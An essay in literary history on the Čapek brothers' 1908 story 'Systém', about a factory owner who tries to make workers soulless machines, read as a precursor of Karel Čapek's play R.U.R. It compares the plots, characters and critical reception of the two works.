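# The Čapek brothers' story "Systém" (1908) as a precursor of R.U.R.

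## The Čapek brothers, the story of 1908 and the play of 1920

"Systém" is a comic story by the Czech writers Josef and Karel Čapek, first published in 1908. A factory owner named Ripraton tries to turn his workers into perfect machines by removing everything that might wake feeling in them, and they eventually destroy his factory and kill his wife and children. Twelve years later Karel Čapek published the play *R.U.R.*, short for *Rossum's Universal Robots*, in which manufactured workers rise up and exterminate humankind. The play made him internationally famous and gave other languages the word "robot", which Josef had suggested. The story is only a few pages long and far less known. Ripraton's workers are living people, chosen because they think and want so little, whereas the play's Robots are artificial beings made in a factory from synthetic organic matter.

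### The brothers

Josef Čapek was born in 1887 in Hronov, in north-eastern Bohemia, and Karel in 1890 in the nearby mining village of Malé Svatoňovice. Their sister Helena, the eldest of the three, later wrote a book about both brothers, according to Brzezińska-Winkiel's study of their childhood landscape, *Ogród Karkonosza Josefa i Karela Čapków jako miejsce autobiograficzne* (2020). Their father was a doctor to the miners. Soon after Karel's birth, he moved the family to Úpice, a small industrial town in the Krkonoše foothills, and opened his own practice.

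Úpice depended on textile mills and craft workshops. The literary-historical chapter *Karel Čapek* describes how Karel met the townspeople in the waiting room of his father, a doctor, went with him on his rounds, and knew both the workers' quarters and the countryside. In his own words, modern machines left him "enchanted and frightened". Josef knew them more closely, having finished weaving school and worked as a hand in one of the factories before his parents gave way and let him train as a painter. It would be rash to derive "Systém" from these experiences, but Josef had already been a factory worker when the brothers mocked a factory owner's ideas about labour in the story.

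Karel meanwhile attended grammar schools in Hradec Králové and Brno. In 1907 the parents moved to Prague, where Josef was studying at the School of Applied Arts. Karel finished school in Prague and began a philosophy degree in 1909. The move brought the brothers together again, and they started to publish that year. Koldová (2015), in *Josef Čapek (monografická studie)*, identifies the first text as Josef's own story "Pokušení bratra Tranquilla" ("The Temptation of Brother Tranquillus"). "Návrat věštce Hermotima" ("The Return of the Seer Hermotimus") followed a month later, signed "Bratři Čapkové" (the Brothers Čapek). Josef published only under this joint name for about four years.

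The brothers wrote sketches, parodies, aphorisms and feuilletons, the light essays that Czech newspapers ran for entertainment. Some went to the daily *Lidové noviny*, and many went to three magazines of the journalist Karel Horký, *Národní obzor*, *Horkého týdeník* and *Stopa*. They usually mocked literary posing, above all the ornate style of the Decadents, and the absurdity of social institutions. Their double signature puzzled people. In the preface to their 1918 collection, the brothers recalled a rumour that no such authors existed and that the name was a bluff, or the fancy pseudonym of a single writer. They also wrote that they had burst into literature very early and "in a state of complete literary savagery", without knowing that writing in pairs was at all unusual.

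How the brothers divided the work is unknown. Koldová doubts that anyone will establish which brother contributed what to a given story, and in her study of Josef she treats the joint pieces as if he had written them alone, because she has no way to separate the contributions. Karel wrote *R.U.R.* by himself, but calling "Systém" his first attempt at the theme credits him with an idea or wording that may have been Josef's. The brothers continued to collaborate after *R.U.R.* They joined the staff of *Lidové noviny* in 1921 and wrote the plays *Ze života hmyzu* (*The Insect Play*) and *Adam Stvořitel* (*Adam the Creator*) together in the 1920s. Josef also illustrated his brother's books and designed for the stage.

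### Titles, dates and editions

The story came out in *Národní obzor* in 1908, according to *Utopie*, a Czech study of the utopian genre between the wars. Karel was eighteen and still at school. The story is among the oldest pieces the brothers later thought worth keeping. Most of those date from 1909 and 1910, and Koldová places none before 1908.

The brothers' working title for "Systém" was "Moře, systém, žena" ("Sea, System, Woman"), after the sea in which the characters float while they talk, the system that Ripraton explains to them, and the women who bring it down. It is not known why the brothers dropped two of the three words. Jan Schneider, in a 2000 article on the story, thought the longer title more poetic, more explicit and more concrete. Zdeňka Kalnická, in *Čapkové a metafora ženy (povídka „Systém“)*, agrees that it is more explicit and concrete, but not that it is more poetic.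 In her view, the sea and the woman carry the story's deeper meaning, and they do so better when the title names only the system. Her argument is stronger, if only because the long title gives away the ending.

The brothers' first two books came out in the reverse order of their writing. *Zářivé hlubiny* (*The Luminous Depths*), with stories from 1910 to 1912, appeared in 1916. The older and lighter pieces followed in 1918 in *Krakonošova zahrada* (*Krakonoš's Garden*), a selection drawn mainly from *Horkého týdeník* and *Stopa*. It also includes "Systém", which came from a different magazine and was a year or two older than most of the other pieces. Krakonoš is the mountain spirit of the Krkonoše, and in legend some lost travellers find their way into his secret garden. The brothers applied the name to the valley of the river Úpa where they grew up; Brzezińska-Winkiel notes that it also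 suggests the real garden behind the family's house in Úpice. In the preface, they offer another legend about the garden's origin, less gripping than the old one "but our own", and ask for some indulgence, since the book is by two people of about twenty.

The ten years between magazine and book have caused some confusion. Kalnická, for example, dates "Systém" to 1918 throughout. She quotes it from *Ze společné tvorby* ("From the Joint Work"), the volume of the brothers' collected writings that Emanuel Macek edited in 1982, where the story fills pages 17 to 23, but 1918 is the year of the earlier collection that this volume reprints. The date matters little to her interpretation of the story's symbols, but it matters a good deal to a comparison with *R.U.R.* A story written in 1918 would be a product of the First World War, two years older than the play and perhaps a sketch for it. The brothers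 in fact wrote "Systém" for a magazine six years before the war, when they were very young and neither had published a book. They then chose to reprint it in 1918, shortly before Karel wrote about Robots.

*Krakonošova zahrada* stayed in print between the wars, with a third edition of 133 pages, Čapkové (1929), in the Prague publisher Aventinum's series of the brothers' works. "System" reached English readers only in the 1960s, when the American editor Sam Moskowitz (1967) included it in *Masterpieces of Science Fiction*. It fills eight pages between A. Merritt's "The People of the Pit" and a story by Hugo Gernsback, the founder of the first science fiction magazine. The anthology ranges from Cyrano de Bergerac to the 1930s, and by then a Czech newspaper joke about factory management counted as early science fiction. The Science Fiction Awards Database's *Karel Capek* dates the anthology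 to 1966, as is usual, but other bibliographies have February 1967. The database entry credits both brothers for the story but lists no translator. Hyperion Press reprinted the anthology, Moskowitz's *Masterpieces of science fiction* (1974), in its series of genre classics.

### Czech utopias before 1914

Czech critics of the period called almost any fiction about invented societies, time travel or miraculous machines "utopian literature". Pavla Veselá points out in *Translating Utopia in the Czech Lands* that only a small fraction of these works set out to imagine a better world.

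Few Czech utopias were written before 1908. *Utopie*, which describes Czech literature as poor in the genre, sorts them into two lines. In a serious utopia, a traveller finds an ideally ordered place and describes how it works, usually with very little plot. The Czech example is by the seventeenth-century educator Comenius, who put a utopian island state into one part of his *Škola na jevišti* (*School on the Stage*, 1656). The comic line parodies such places or uses them to mock conditions at home, as Swift did in *Gulliver's Travels*. It reached Czech fiction only in 1888, with two novels by Svatopluk Čech about Matěj Brouček, a paunchy Prague householder who gets drunk at his inn and ends up first on the Moon and then in the fifteenth century. On the Moon he meets ethereal beings who live for art and worship it in a temple. In the fifteenth century he meets the Hussites, religious warriors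 ready to die for their faith. Neither the art nor the faith moves Brouček. Much of the comedy comes from judging great matters by how they affect a small man's comfort, a device the Čapeks later used in their own fantastic works.

About a decade before Brouček, Jakub Arbes had written a darker story, the short novel *Newtonův mozek* (*Newton's Brain*). Its narrator has a kind of time machine, well before H. G. Wells wrote about one, and travels into the past, where he sees one bloody battle after another. Arbes was disillusioned with science and reason at a time when Jules Verne's readers were learning to delight in inventions. *Utopie* counts his book as a serious utopia that is also a negative one, written when serious utopias still usually presented the order they described in a favourable light. In the sense relevant to "Systém", a negative utopia is a story about a planned ideal order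 that proves inhuman or collapses.

Few works in the genre appeared in Czech after Arbes and Čech. It revived somewhat in the years before the First World War, with the first scientific-fantastic novels by writers such as Karel Hloucha, most of whom are little read today. "Systém" belongs to this revival. *Utopie* describes it as containing a negative utopia in miniature, with comic or rather grotesque features, which places it between the two older lines. Ripraton has a complete plan for an ideal establishment, as in a serious utopia, but he explains it while floating in the sea, to two strangers who, like him, are in the water against their will.

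Czech utopias became common only in the first half of the 1920s, beginning with *R.U.R.* Critics at the time attributed this to the upheaval of the war and to the mechanisation and uniformity of modern life. The war cannot be a reason for "Systém", which dates from 1908, but mechanisation and uniformity can, because mill towns experienced them early.

### *R.U.R.*

The play is set on a remote island, in a factory that makes artificial people and sells them worldwide as cheap labour. Old Rossum, the physiologist who discovered the living matter they are made of, wanted to prove God unnecessary, but his successors want to supply workers. Harry Domin, the general manager, believes that Robots will free humankind from toil and poverty and return it to paradise. In the prologue a young visitor, Helena Glory, arrives to take up the Robots' cause. She mistakes a Robot secretary for a woman and the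 human managers for Robots. Within the hour she is engaged to Domin. Ten years later, people have armed the Robots and used them in wars, and humans, with no work left to do, have stopped having children. At Helena's urging, the physiologist Dr Gall has secretly begun to make some Robots more like people. Helena burns the only instructions for producing the living substance. The Robots, who now regard humans as parasites, revolt across the world, surround the house where the last managers are holding out, and kill them.

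They spare one man, the builder Alquist, because he works with his hands as they do. He cannot recover the lost formula, and without it the Robots will die out too. In the last act he notices two of Gall's altered Robots, Primus and a second Helena, who was made to look like the first. To test them, he proposes to dissect one, and each offers to die in place of the other. Alquist sends them out into the world as a new Adam and Eve.

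Holý (2018), in *Karel Čapek*, a commentary on the play for students, writes that Čapek finished *R.U.R.* in the spring of 1920, that it came out as a book in November, and that the National Theatre in Prague staged it in January 1921. A Medley of Potpourri's *R.U.R* (2019) dates the staging to 25 January. Čapek finished the play a month after the premiere of *Loupežník* (*The Outlaw*), a summery love comedy that the brothers had begun together in Paris in 1911. Holý stresses how different the two plays are. By 1920 Karel had lived through the war and an illness that his doctors wrongly believed to be fatal, and he had lost the faith in technology that many modern artists of his generation once shared. John M. Jordan, in *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word ‘Robot’*, also connects the play with Čapek's horror at the mechanical and chemical weapons of the war.

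Several leading Prague critics reviewed the premiere warmly, but the radical left did not. In the newspaper *Rudé právo*, Arnošt Dvořák called the play "brilliant kitsch" and predicted that it would soon be translated into German, perhaps even into English, and would triumph in theatres across Europe. The prediction proved accurate. Otto Pick's German version, which The Online Books Page lists under the title *WUR*, came out in 1922. Because "Rossum" plays on the Czech *rozum*, "reason", Pick renamed the firm Werstand, after the German *Verstand*. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Čapek, Karel* records two English versions from 1923, one by Paul Selver with Nigel Playfair and one by Selver alone. By that year the play was available in some thirty languages. "Systém" was not translated into English for another four decades.

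## What happens in "Systém"

### Three men in the water

Two men board a pleasure boat without knowing that the other passengers all belong to a religious party. When the party notices them, it throws them into the sea "for some indecency or other". A third passenger, the factory owner and planter John Andrew Ripraton, protests, and after a while he ends up in the sea too. The party supplies lifebelts.

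The men do not know which way land lies, but this does not seem to trouble them. They let a slow current carry them and the waves rock them, and the narrators use the term "fellow travellers", as if this were an ordinary voyage. The conversation turns to the labour question, then the usual name for the conflict between industrial workers and their employers. Ripraton explains his model factory and the other two listen. They stop only to look out for an approaching wave, a slimy sea creature, a drifting beam or a thicket of seaweed.

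The two listeners also tell the story. Kalnická thinks they probably speak for the Čapeks, which would suit a story by two authors. She also points out that nearly all the action takes place at sea, while the factory is only described in conversation. Readers never enter it or meet a worker. They hear about it first from its proud owner and then from a letter reporting its end.

*Utopie* says that comic utopias kept the traveller of serious utopias but made him a plaything of events. The two men in "Systém" are travellers of this kind. They go on a voyage and have an adventure, but they never reach an ideal place, and the founder of the ideal establishment instead lands in the water next to them.

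The narration is as relaxed as the swimmers. Kalnická notes how often the brothers use semicolons, a habit Karel kept in his later prose. She connects it with the flow of the sea, because a semicolon lets a sentence run on without forcing a logical link between its parts. The Czech critic Jan Mukařovský explained the semicolons in the later prose more simply: they end a sentence without a sharp break in intonation before the next. His explanation is enough for "Systém" too, since most of the story is talk.

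### Ripraton's system

Ripraton's parents also owned factories, and striking workers murdered them. He blames their deaths on flaws in their system rather than on the way factory owners treated workers, and he believes an improved system will spare him the same fate. His plan therefore has to make workers as productive as possible and harmless to their employer.

Ripraton thinks he can achieve both by removing the worker's "soul", by which he means more or less everything in a person that does not help production: feelings, wishes, a sense of beauty. In his view, a worker without a soul becomes the most efficient machine and has no reason to strike. *Utopie* calls this the ideal of the worker-machine and notes the inhuman consistency with which Ripraton puts it into practice.

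The factory owner begins by looking for recruits who "think nothing, know nothing and want nothing", so that there is as little as possible to remove. They are ordinary human beings, the least demanding he can find, and the selection itself does not change them.

These people still have bodies, so Ripraton systematically cuts down what he calls their "digestive and sexual interests". He cannot abolish either, and sex is the more dangerous of the two because it brings women into the factory. "Woman is the enemy of every system," he tells the other swimmers. He says she awakens "aesthetic, family, ethical, social, romantic, poetic and generally cultural feelings", which are roughly what he means by a soul. Kalnická compares this with Hegel's remark, made in a rather different context, that womankind is the eternal irony of the community because women turn the general purposes of government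 into private and family ones.

Ripraton would like to exclude women. Since he cannot, he lets his workers have a woman only once in a while, and only at night, so that they never see her beauty. This is supposed to satisfy their sexual appetite without waking any of the feelings on the list.

Ripraton both devised this system and runs it, which is unusual compared with the characters of later Czech utopias. *Utopie* finds two recurring types in the works of the 1920s and 1930s. One is the inventor, often a muddle-headed, impractical man who disappears from the plot early. The other is the businessman or ruler who takes over the invention to gain power. Ripraton is mainly an early example of the businessman, a type absent from classic utopias, but he is also an inventor. Because he applies the system himself, exactly as he intended, its effects can't be blamed on greedy people misusing a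 good idea.

Karel Čapek later said that writers of utopias leave familiar reality behind to carry out a thought experiment. Ripraton carries out his experiment on a workforce, but talks about it as calmly as if it were only hypothetical.

### The seaweed and the letter

The lecture ends when Ripraton, who wanted to control every movement in his factory, drifts into a thicket of seaweed and loses control of his own movements. The current carries his two listeners away, and they leave him "hopelessly imprisoned on the waters like a moored buoy". The listeners reach the shore without any plan.

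Later they visit him to make sure that he also reached land safely. They find him safe, just as he is learning from a letter that his workers have rebelled, destroyed the factory, and killed his wife and children.

The cause was an accident at night. Despite all the precautions, women came into the workers' lives in a way that Ripraton had not planned, and they aroused in the workers a desire for happiness. He had correctly predicted this effect when he said that women were the enemies of every system. But he had not allowed for chance, as Kalnická observes, although his whole system depended on nothing unexpected happening at night.

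The workers, who supposedly wanted nothing, now wanted to be happy and had no way to become so within the factory. *Utopie* describes them as worker-machines in whom humanity awakens. It also counts their leaders, along with those of the Robots and of the newts in Karel's novel *Válka s Mloky* (*War with the Newts*, 1936), as potential founders of their own utopian realms. "Systém" does not follow the workers that far. The two narrators have come to ask after an acquaintance and are not concerned with what happens to the workers after the rising.

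Ripraton survived because he was away when an accident destroyed his factory. In Kalnická's reading, he was "travelling" across the sea at the time. If so, he owes his life to the religious party that threw him off its boat, and perhaps also to the seaweed that kept him in the water longer than the others.

The brothers keep all the violence at a distance. The strikers killed Ripraton's parents years before the story begins, and the revolt takes place while the narrators are elsewhere. Mukařovský noticed that in Karel's later prose the most important part of an event often happens "behind the scene", and Kalnická finds the same technique in "Systém". She is thinking mainly of the sea, which lies behind the talk about the factory and which she reads as a symbol, as she does the women. The description fits the revolt at least as well. If the brothers had shown the killing of the children, they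 would have found it very difficult to go on joking. Instead, they report it briefly in a letter and turn at once to the owner's reaction.

### What Ripraton overlooks

Ripraton's precautions contradict his theory. If his workers really had no soul, seeing a beautiful woman would not affect them. He hides the women because he expects it to, so he must suspect that the workers still have feelings. He has chosen people who want very little and treats them as if they could not want anything, but the accident shows that they can.

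Ripraton blamed his parents' deaths on the execution of their idea rather than the idea itself. He could now explain the deaths of his wife and children the same way. An admirer of the system could likewise argue that it worked until something went wrong, and that stricter supervision at night would have saved it. No disaster could refute a theory defended this way. Each one would lead to a more thorough system and, judging by the two in the story, to a worse disaster. The first killed two factory owners, while the second destroyed a factory and killed people who had no part in designing the system.

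Ripraton also never applies his theory to himself. He has a wife and children, although he considers family feelings fatal to good work. He knows how beauty affects people, presumably from experience. He shows ethical feelings when he protests against the religious party throwing two strangers overboard. Yet within minutes he recommends to those same strangers a factory that excludes unsuitable feelings, much as the party excluded unsuitable people from its boat.

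The two listeners do not argue with Ripraton, ask for proof or express outrage, and the calm of the conversation is the main source of the comedy. He talks about depriving people of love and beauty as if it were a technical improvement, while he bobs in a lifebelt and watches for driftwood. The setting makes him ridiculous before anything has gone wrong at the factory, so the brothers do not need a character to contradict him.

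The story does not simply defend the workers, though. They awaken to a desire for happiness, and then they kill a woman and her children. Kalnická observes that everything connected with the system begins and ends in death, and the workers take part in this as much as their employer does. The brothers do not explain how a wish for happiness turns into murder. Perhaps the workers had no practice with ethical and social feelings because Ripraton had kept them from having any, but the story is too short and too flippant to settle the point.

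The story stays flippant to the end. Ripraton reads the letter and is able to weep "without a hitch". The Czech phrase, *bez závady*, contains the ordinary word for a defect, so his grief sounds like a machine in good working order. Kalnická reads the tears more kindly, suggesting that his long stay in the sea may have enabled him to shed them. The wording better supports the harsher reading, because it leaves out the sympathy a bereaved father would normally receive. Even so, the tears are real, and they show that Ripraton has the feelings he called useless in his workers.

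## What R.U.R. kept and what it changed

Ripraton's system fails because his workers are people, who still have feelings that can be awakened. The manufacturers in *R.U.R.* seem to have solved this problem by building their workers from scratch, which lets them leave out anything the work does not require.

| | "Systém" (1908) | *R.U.R.* (1920) |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | Living people whom Ripraton selects and deprives | Artificial beings of organic matter |
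| Reach | One owner's factory | Sales to the whole world |
| What wakes feeling | Women, through an accident at night | Chiefly Dr Gall's secret changes, at Helena's request |
| What the rebels destroy | The factory and the owner's family | Humankind, but not the factories |
| Survivor | Ripraton, who is away | Alquist, who works with his hands |

### Selecting workers and designing them

In *R.U.R.*, Domin tells Helena Glory the history of the invention. Old Rossum wanted to copy a human being exactly, down to the appendix, the tonsils and the navel. He took ten years to make a man, who lived for three days. His nephew, an engineer, thought this was nonsense and took up anatomy to see what he could omit or simplify. Young Rossum reasoned that a human being feels joy, plays the violin, wants to go for a walk and needs to do many other things that are useless for weaving or adding up. Domin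 adds that making artificial workers is the same as making diesel engines, which should have no tassels or ornaments.

Domin then asks Helena what kind of worker is best in practice. She suggests an honest and devoted one, but he says it is the cheapest, the one with the fewest needs. Young Rossum removed everything that did not directly serve work, and so "threw out the human being and made the Robot".

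Ripraton looked for much the same worker when he chose his recruits, and he would have had no more use than young Rossum for one who played the violin or went for walks. Since his parents' murder, however, Ripraton has removed workers' feelings mainly because he fears what they lead to, whereas young Rossum removes them because they make the product complicated and expensive.

Another important difference is that Ripraton takes something from his workers, who could have had families and seen beautiful things. The managers in R.U.R. think a Robot has never had anything to lose. When Helena arrives on behalf of the League of Humanity to free the Robots, she first has to convince the managers that Robots are beings who can be freed.

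Domin's speech differs slightly in Selver and Playfair's English version, Capek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1923). The violin becomes a piano, and young Rossum also rejects "everything that makes man more expensive", a phrase absent from the Czech text as reprinted in 1994. Other changes are more serious. The cast list omits Damon, who heads the Robots' government in the Czech last act. According to Seton Hill University's web page *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, Selver merged two Robots into one and toned down the ending, and a 1990s translation in the reader *Toward the Radical Center* restored Damon's final speech. The literary journal Blackbird (2022) republished the altered acting edition, but recommends a later unabridged translation to readers who want to get closer to Čapek's original.

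### Appetites, wishes and faces

Ripraton could only reduce his workers' interest in food and sex, while the Robots have no interest in either. They lack a sense of taste, and according to Hallemeier, who is in charge of their education, you can feed them pineapples or straw. Old Rossum had copied the sexual glands, but manufactured workers do not need them. Male and female Robots are indifferent to each other, and the company makes female ones only because customers are used to women as maids, shop assistants and typists.

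On this point Ripraton's workers have more in common with the citizens in Yevgeny Zamyatin's novel *We*, also written in 1920. Holý's *Karel Čapek* describes how the state in that novel designates people by numbers and allows sex only by special permit at fixed hours. Zamyatin's citizens are also living people, and the state has to ration sex because it can't remove their desire for it.

The Robots have no wishes, even about their own lives. To prove that his typist Sulla is a Robot, Domin offers to have her dissected, and Sulla agrees. Helena asks whether she is afraid of death. "I don't know it," Sulla replies. The Robot Marius says the same when Domin asks whether he would pity her, and both Robots know only that she would stop moving.

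In the prologue the Robots dress like people. Ten years later they wear belted linen blouses with a brass number on the chest. They still have names, but the managers chose some of them carelessly. Two Robots are called Marius and Sulla because the managers thought the originals were lovers, but they were Roman generals who fought each other. The Robots' faces are nearly all alike, which Gall regrets only when a hundred thousand Robots are standing silently outside the house.

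Ripraton has to keep his workers from even seeing a woman, whereas Domin lets missionaries, anarchists and the Salvation Army preach to the Robots freely, and offers Helena the same opportunity. The Robots remember every word but do not act on any of it. At this point in the play, they seem to be the worker-machines that Ripraton wanted.

### Cheap labour for everyone

Ripraton uses his system only in his own business, so a competitor could have ignored it. The Rossum factory sells its workers, fifteen thousand a day, and posters in its office advertise Robots to customers who want to make their own products more cheaply. Fifteen years before the prologue, a Robot cost ten thousand dollars; in the prologue it costs a hundred and twenty, clothes included. It does the work of two and a half people for three quarters of a cent an hour. Busman, the commercial director, finds it funny that other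 factories must either buy Robots quickly or go bankrupt.

Domin admits that workers everywhere will lose their jobs. But in ten years, he says, there will be so much wheat and cloth that things will have no price, and people will do only what they love. He concedes that "terrible things" may happen first. Alquist objects that there was something good in serving others and virtue in work and tiredness. Domin replies that they can't take account of such losses when they are remaking the world.

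This hope has no equivalent in "Systém". Ripraton wants to remove workers' souls so that they will work better, whereas Domin sells workers without souls so that no human soul need go dull at someone else's machine. He still defends this on the last day, when the Robots are at the garden fence. *Utopie* places Domin beside Ripraton among the businessmen, but also finds traits of a utopian in him.

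The brothers made Ripraton ridiculous from the start of "Systém", whereas *R.U.R.* gives Domin a serious case. In a 1922 passage quoted in Holý's *Karel Čapek*, Čapek wrote that all the characters in the play are right, including Domin with his dream of a higher humanity. But Alquist points out that this was never the company's dream, since young Rossum was thinking of billions and the shareholders of dividends.

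### What happened between 1908 and 1920

*The Principles of Scientific Management*, which people now think of when they read "Systém", was published in 1911, three years after the story. In it, Frederick Winslow Taylor wanted managers to study each task, set the best way to do it and select suitable workers. He notoriously wrote that a man fit for handling pig iron would mentally resemble an ox, which sounds much like Ripraton's recruitment policy. Taylor had been writing about factory management since the 1890s, so such ideas were in circulation before the book, but linking them to the Čapeks would need separate evidence.

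"Systém" came out in 1908, five years before Henry Ford introduced the moving assembly line for complete cars, so it cannot be a reply to the assembly line. Ripraton's system depends on what sort of person works in the factory and what that person is allowed to want, not on how parts move through it.

The brothers could find factories much closer to home, in Úpice and in Czech fiction. *Sen o továrně*, a study of the factory in literature, singles out Josef K. Šlejhar's novel *Peklo* (*Hell*, 1905) as an exceptional Czech attempt to master this fairly new setting. It adds that writers had paid attention to factories almost from the start.

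By 1920 Karel Čapek could draw on the assembly line, and Domin describes one in his factory. The factory has vats for livers and brains, spinning mills for nerves and veins, and then a hall where workers put the Robots together "like automobiles". Each worker attaches one part, and the product moves on by itself to the next worker. All the factory's workers, including those on this line, are Robots.

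The First World War and the Russian revolution of 1917 also came between the two works. Holý's *Karel Čapek* connects *R.U.R.* with the "mass drama" that the war and the revolutions brought to the stage. In his view, the silent crowd of Robots can suggest both workers at a conveyor belt and revolutionary violence. Prague audiences had recently seen another play about an industrial catastrophe, Georg Kaiser's *Gas*, in which a gigantic factory supplies the whole world with energy. It was performed there in German in May 1919 and in Czech that October.

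The war also appears in the plot. In the first act, Helena reads in a newspaper that Robot soldiers in the Balkans have killed more than seven hundred thousand civilians, apparently on their commander's orders. The Robots have not yet revolted at this point, and people are using them to kill.

### How feeling comes back

In "Systém", one accident is enough to wake Ripraton's workers, but the play shows signs of trouble long before anyone tries to make the Robots more human. Now and then a Robot throws down whatever it is holding, stands still and gnashes its teeth. The managers call this "Robots' cramp" and send the Robot to the stamping mill to be crushed. Domin considers it a manufacturing fault, while Helena says at once that it is the soul.

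In R.U.R., efficiency also requires some feeling, a possibility Ripraton never considers in "Systém". Young Rossum simplified the nervous system so far that Robots barely notice pain, and as Stepney (2019) points out, this makes them prone to damage. They break fingers and put their hands into machines. In the prologue, Gall is therefore working on pain nerves "for industrial reasons". When Helena asks whether this will make the Robots happier, he says they will be less happy but technically more perfect.

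The decisive change comes later and is deliberate. Helena asks Gall to alter the Robots because she pities them and fears they will come to hate people. She thinks they would understand people better if they were a little more human. Gall mainly alters their irritability. He insists that the experiment was his own, but Domin knows that Gall could not refuse Helena because he loves her, "like everyone".

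Ripraton's remark that woman is the enemy of every system applies to *R.U.R.* too. Besides persuading Gall, Helena saves the Robot Radius from the stamping mill, burns the formula, and later, when Radius leads the siege, stops the engineer Fabry from shooting him. The women in "Systém" bring down the factory without intending anything, whereas Helena acts deliberately and with good motives but does not foresee the consequences. In *R.U.R.*, the feeling that damages the system first appears among the managers. They had been living among a hundred thousand Robots without a single woman, and within minutes of Helena's arrival all six wanted to marry her.

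Ripraton's workers woke to a desire for happiness, but Radius, one of the Robots Gall has altered, wants power. He smashes statues, refuses to work and tells Helena that he wants no master. She offers him a post in charge of other Robots, but he wants to be master of people. He answers "I can do everything" when she asks whether there is anything in the world he likes.

### Who is to blame for the revolt

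With the house surrounded, Gall confesses that he changed the Robots and believes this explains nearly everything. Busman calculates that Gall has altered only a few hundred in three years, roughly one for every million ordinary Robots, so his experiments made no practical difference. The real cause, Busman says, is that there are too many Robots. He adds that the managers did not even control this, because demand determines production, and that each "miserable, shopkeeping, dirty order" added a pebble to the avalanche. Alquist blames science, technology and everyone present, including himself. Gall also blames Europe for teaching Robots to fight.

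These explanations are more compatible than the speakers seem to realise. The two leaders, Radius and Damon, are both Gall's work, and the company sold Damon to Le Havre, where the first Robot organisation was later formed. A few hundred altered Robots could supply leaders, but they could not have defeated humankind without the many other Robots and the weapons that customers had paid for. When human workers rose against the Robots who were replacing them and began to smash them, people armed the Robots to put down the revolt. The play therefore includes a workers' revolt like the one in "Systém", but it happens offstage and the Robots crush it.

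The 1923 English version adds another cause, the desire for more life. Old Rossum's artificial matter has "a raging thirst for life", and in lines that Jordan quotes, Radius declares that humankind gave the Robots too little life and they wanted more. Neither passage is in the Czech text of 1994. When Alquist questions the Robots in that text, one says they wanted to be like people, and another says that people gave them weapons, so they had to become masters. Damon tells him to read history and says that anyone who wants to be human must kill and rule.

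Domin reacts to the first news of a revolt as Ripraton reacted to the murder of his parents, by planning a better system. He wants every country to have its own factory, making Robots of a different colour and language, and people to train them to hate Robots with a different trademark so that they can never unite. He explains this plan while he still believes the danger has passed.

### Two revolts and two survivors

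Ripraton's workers destroy the place where they were made to work. By contrast, the Robots' manifesto, addressed to "Robots of the world", orders them to kill all men and women but to preserve the factories, railways, mines and raw materials, and then to go back to work, because "work must not stop". They obey, and a year or so later they are producing more than ever and have nowhere to put the goods. When Alquist asks whom the goods are for, they say the next generation, but they are unable to make new Robots.

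R.U.R. expands the victims from one family to all of humankind and changes the reason one man survives. Ripraton survives by luck. The Robots are about to kill Alquist when Radius decides that he is a Robot, because he works with his hands and builds houses. The Robots are now applying young Rossum's standard to people. Alquist laid bricks for his own peace of mind, but Radius considers only his ability to work and orders him to serve.

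Ripraton weeps for his own family, whereas Alquist tells the Robots that one of his eyes weeps for people and the other for Robots.

### Children and lovers

Humankind is dying out before the Robots attack, as Jordan notes. The newspaper that reports the massacre also reports another week without a single birth. "Systém" has no counterpart to this decline. Helena's old nurse Nana calls it God's punishment, Gall says it is as though nature had taken offence at the making of Robots, and Alquist says women will not bear children to men whom nobody needs. The play leaves open which of them is right, but all three connect the lack of births with the Robots. Domin had expected people without work to perfect themselves, but they stop having children instead.

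The Robots end up in the same position. Without the formula, their machines turn out only bloody lumps of flesh. The Robot Helena provides a way out. Gall had thought her a failure because she was beautiful and no use for anything, and she tells Primus that everyone says she is unfit for work. She has discovered an abandoned house with a garden, where she plays with two dogs and their puppies and puts flowers in her hair. Young Rossum had designed such useless activities out of his workers.

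As the sun comes up, Primus tells Helena she is beautiful, and she goes to the mirror to see what he means. In "Systém", Ripraton relied on darkness to prevent this kind of awakening. The awakening in the story leads to murder, whereas Primus and Helena each offer to die for the other. Čapek seems to have arrived at this ending late. Holý's *Karel Čapek* describes an earlier conclusion in which Busman offers the Robots the manuscript in exchange for the freedom of the last people, and says that Čapek added the scenes with the lovers.

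In his final speech, Alquist predicts that houses and machines will collapse and "systems will fall apart", while love will flower among the ruins. The Czech word for "systems" is *systémy*, the plural of the story's title. The word is too common to prove that Čapek was thinking of Ripraton, but Alquist welcomes what Ripraton feared.

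## How the link between story and play has been read

Karel Čapek often explained what he meant by *R.U.R.* and how he came to write it, but he does not mention "Systém" in his best-known explanations, from 1923 to 1935. Many critics have also looked elsewhere for the play's precursors, among clay servants, living statues and automata, though the 1987 chapter *Utopie* is an exception.

### Čapek's explanations

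Holý's *Karel Čapek* describes a public discussion of the play that St Martin's Theatre held when it reached London in 1923. G. K. Chesterton thought the Robots were products of an industrialisation alienated from life. George Bernard Shaw considered them prefabricated beings without originality or initiative, and told the audience that they were all Robots. Both men took the Robots as a comment on modern people. They are unlikely to have known "Systém", which had no English translation.

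Čapek replied in the London *Saturday Review* that he was more interested in men than in Robots, and that he had wanted to write a comedy partly about science and partly about truth. Wendy Drozenová quotes his explanation in *100 let R. U. R* (2020), a volume of conference papers for the play's centenary, edited by Jemelka and Lesňák. In Čapek's account, old Rossum represents nineteenth-century scientific materialism. Making a homunculus, an artificial little man, is a medieval idea, and young Rossum has to turn it into mass production to keep up with the times. After that, industry controls the people who think they control it, and the machinery cannot stop because stopping it would ruin thousands of people.

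Čapek traced the Robots to both science and industry, but only industry plays a part in "Systém". Drozenová writes that he wanted to warn against mass man and the mechanisation of people more than against a civilisation out of control, though the plot supports both readings. She does not mention Ripraton's workers, who are an obvious example of mechanised people.

Ten years later, in a newspaper column for Christmas Eve 1933, Čapek told the most famous anecdote about the play. Zunt's *Who did actually invent the word "robot" and what does it mean* reproduces it in Norma Comrada's translation. A Professor Chudoba had written about the Oxford Dictionary's account of the word "robot", and this reminded Čapek of an old debt. He wrote that the idea for the play had come to him "in a single, unguarded moment". He rushed to Josef, who was painting at his easel with a second brush in his mouth, and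 Josef told him to write it. Karel did not know what to call the artificial workers. He had thought of *labori*, but it sounded bookish to him. Josef muttered, "Then call them Robots."

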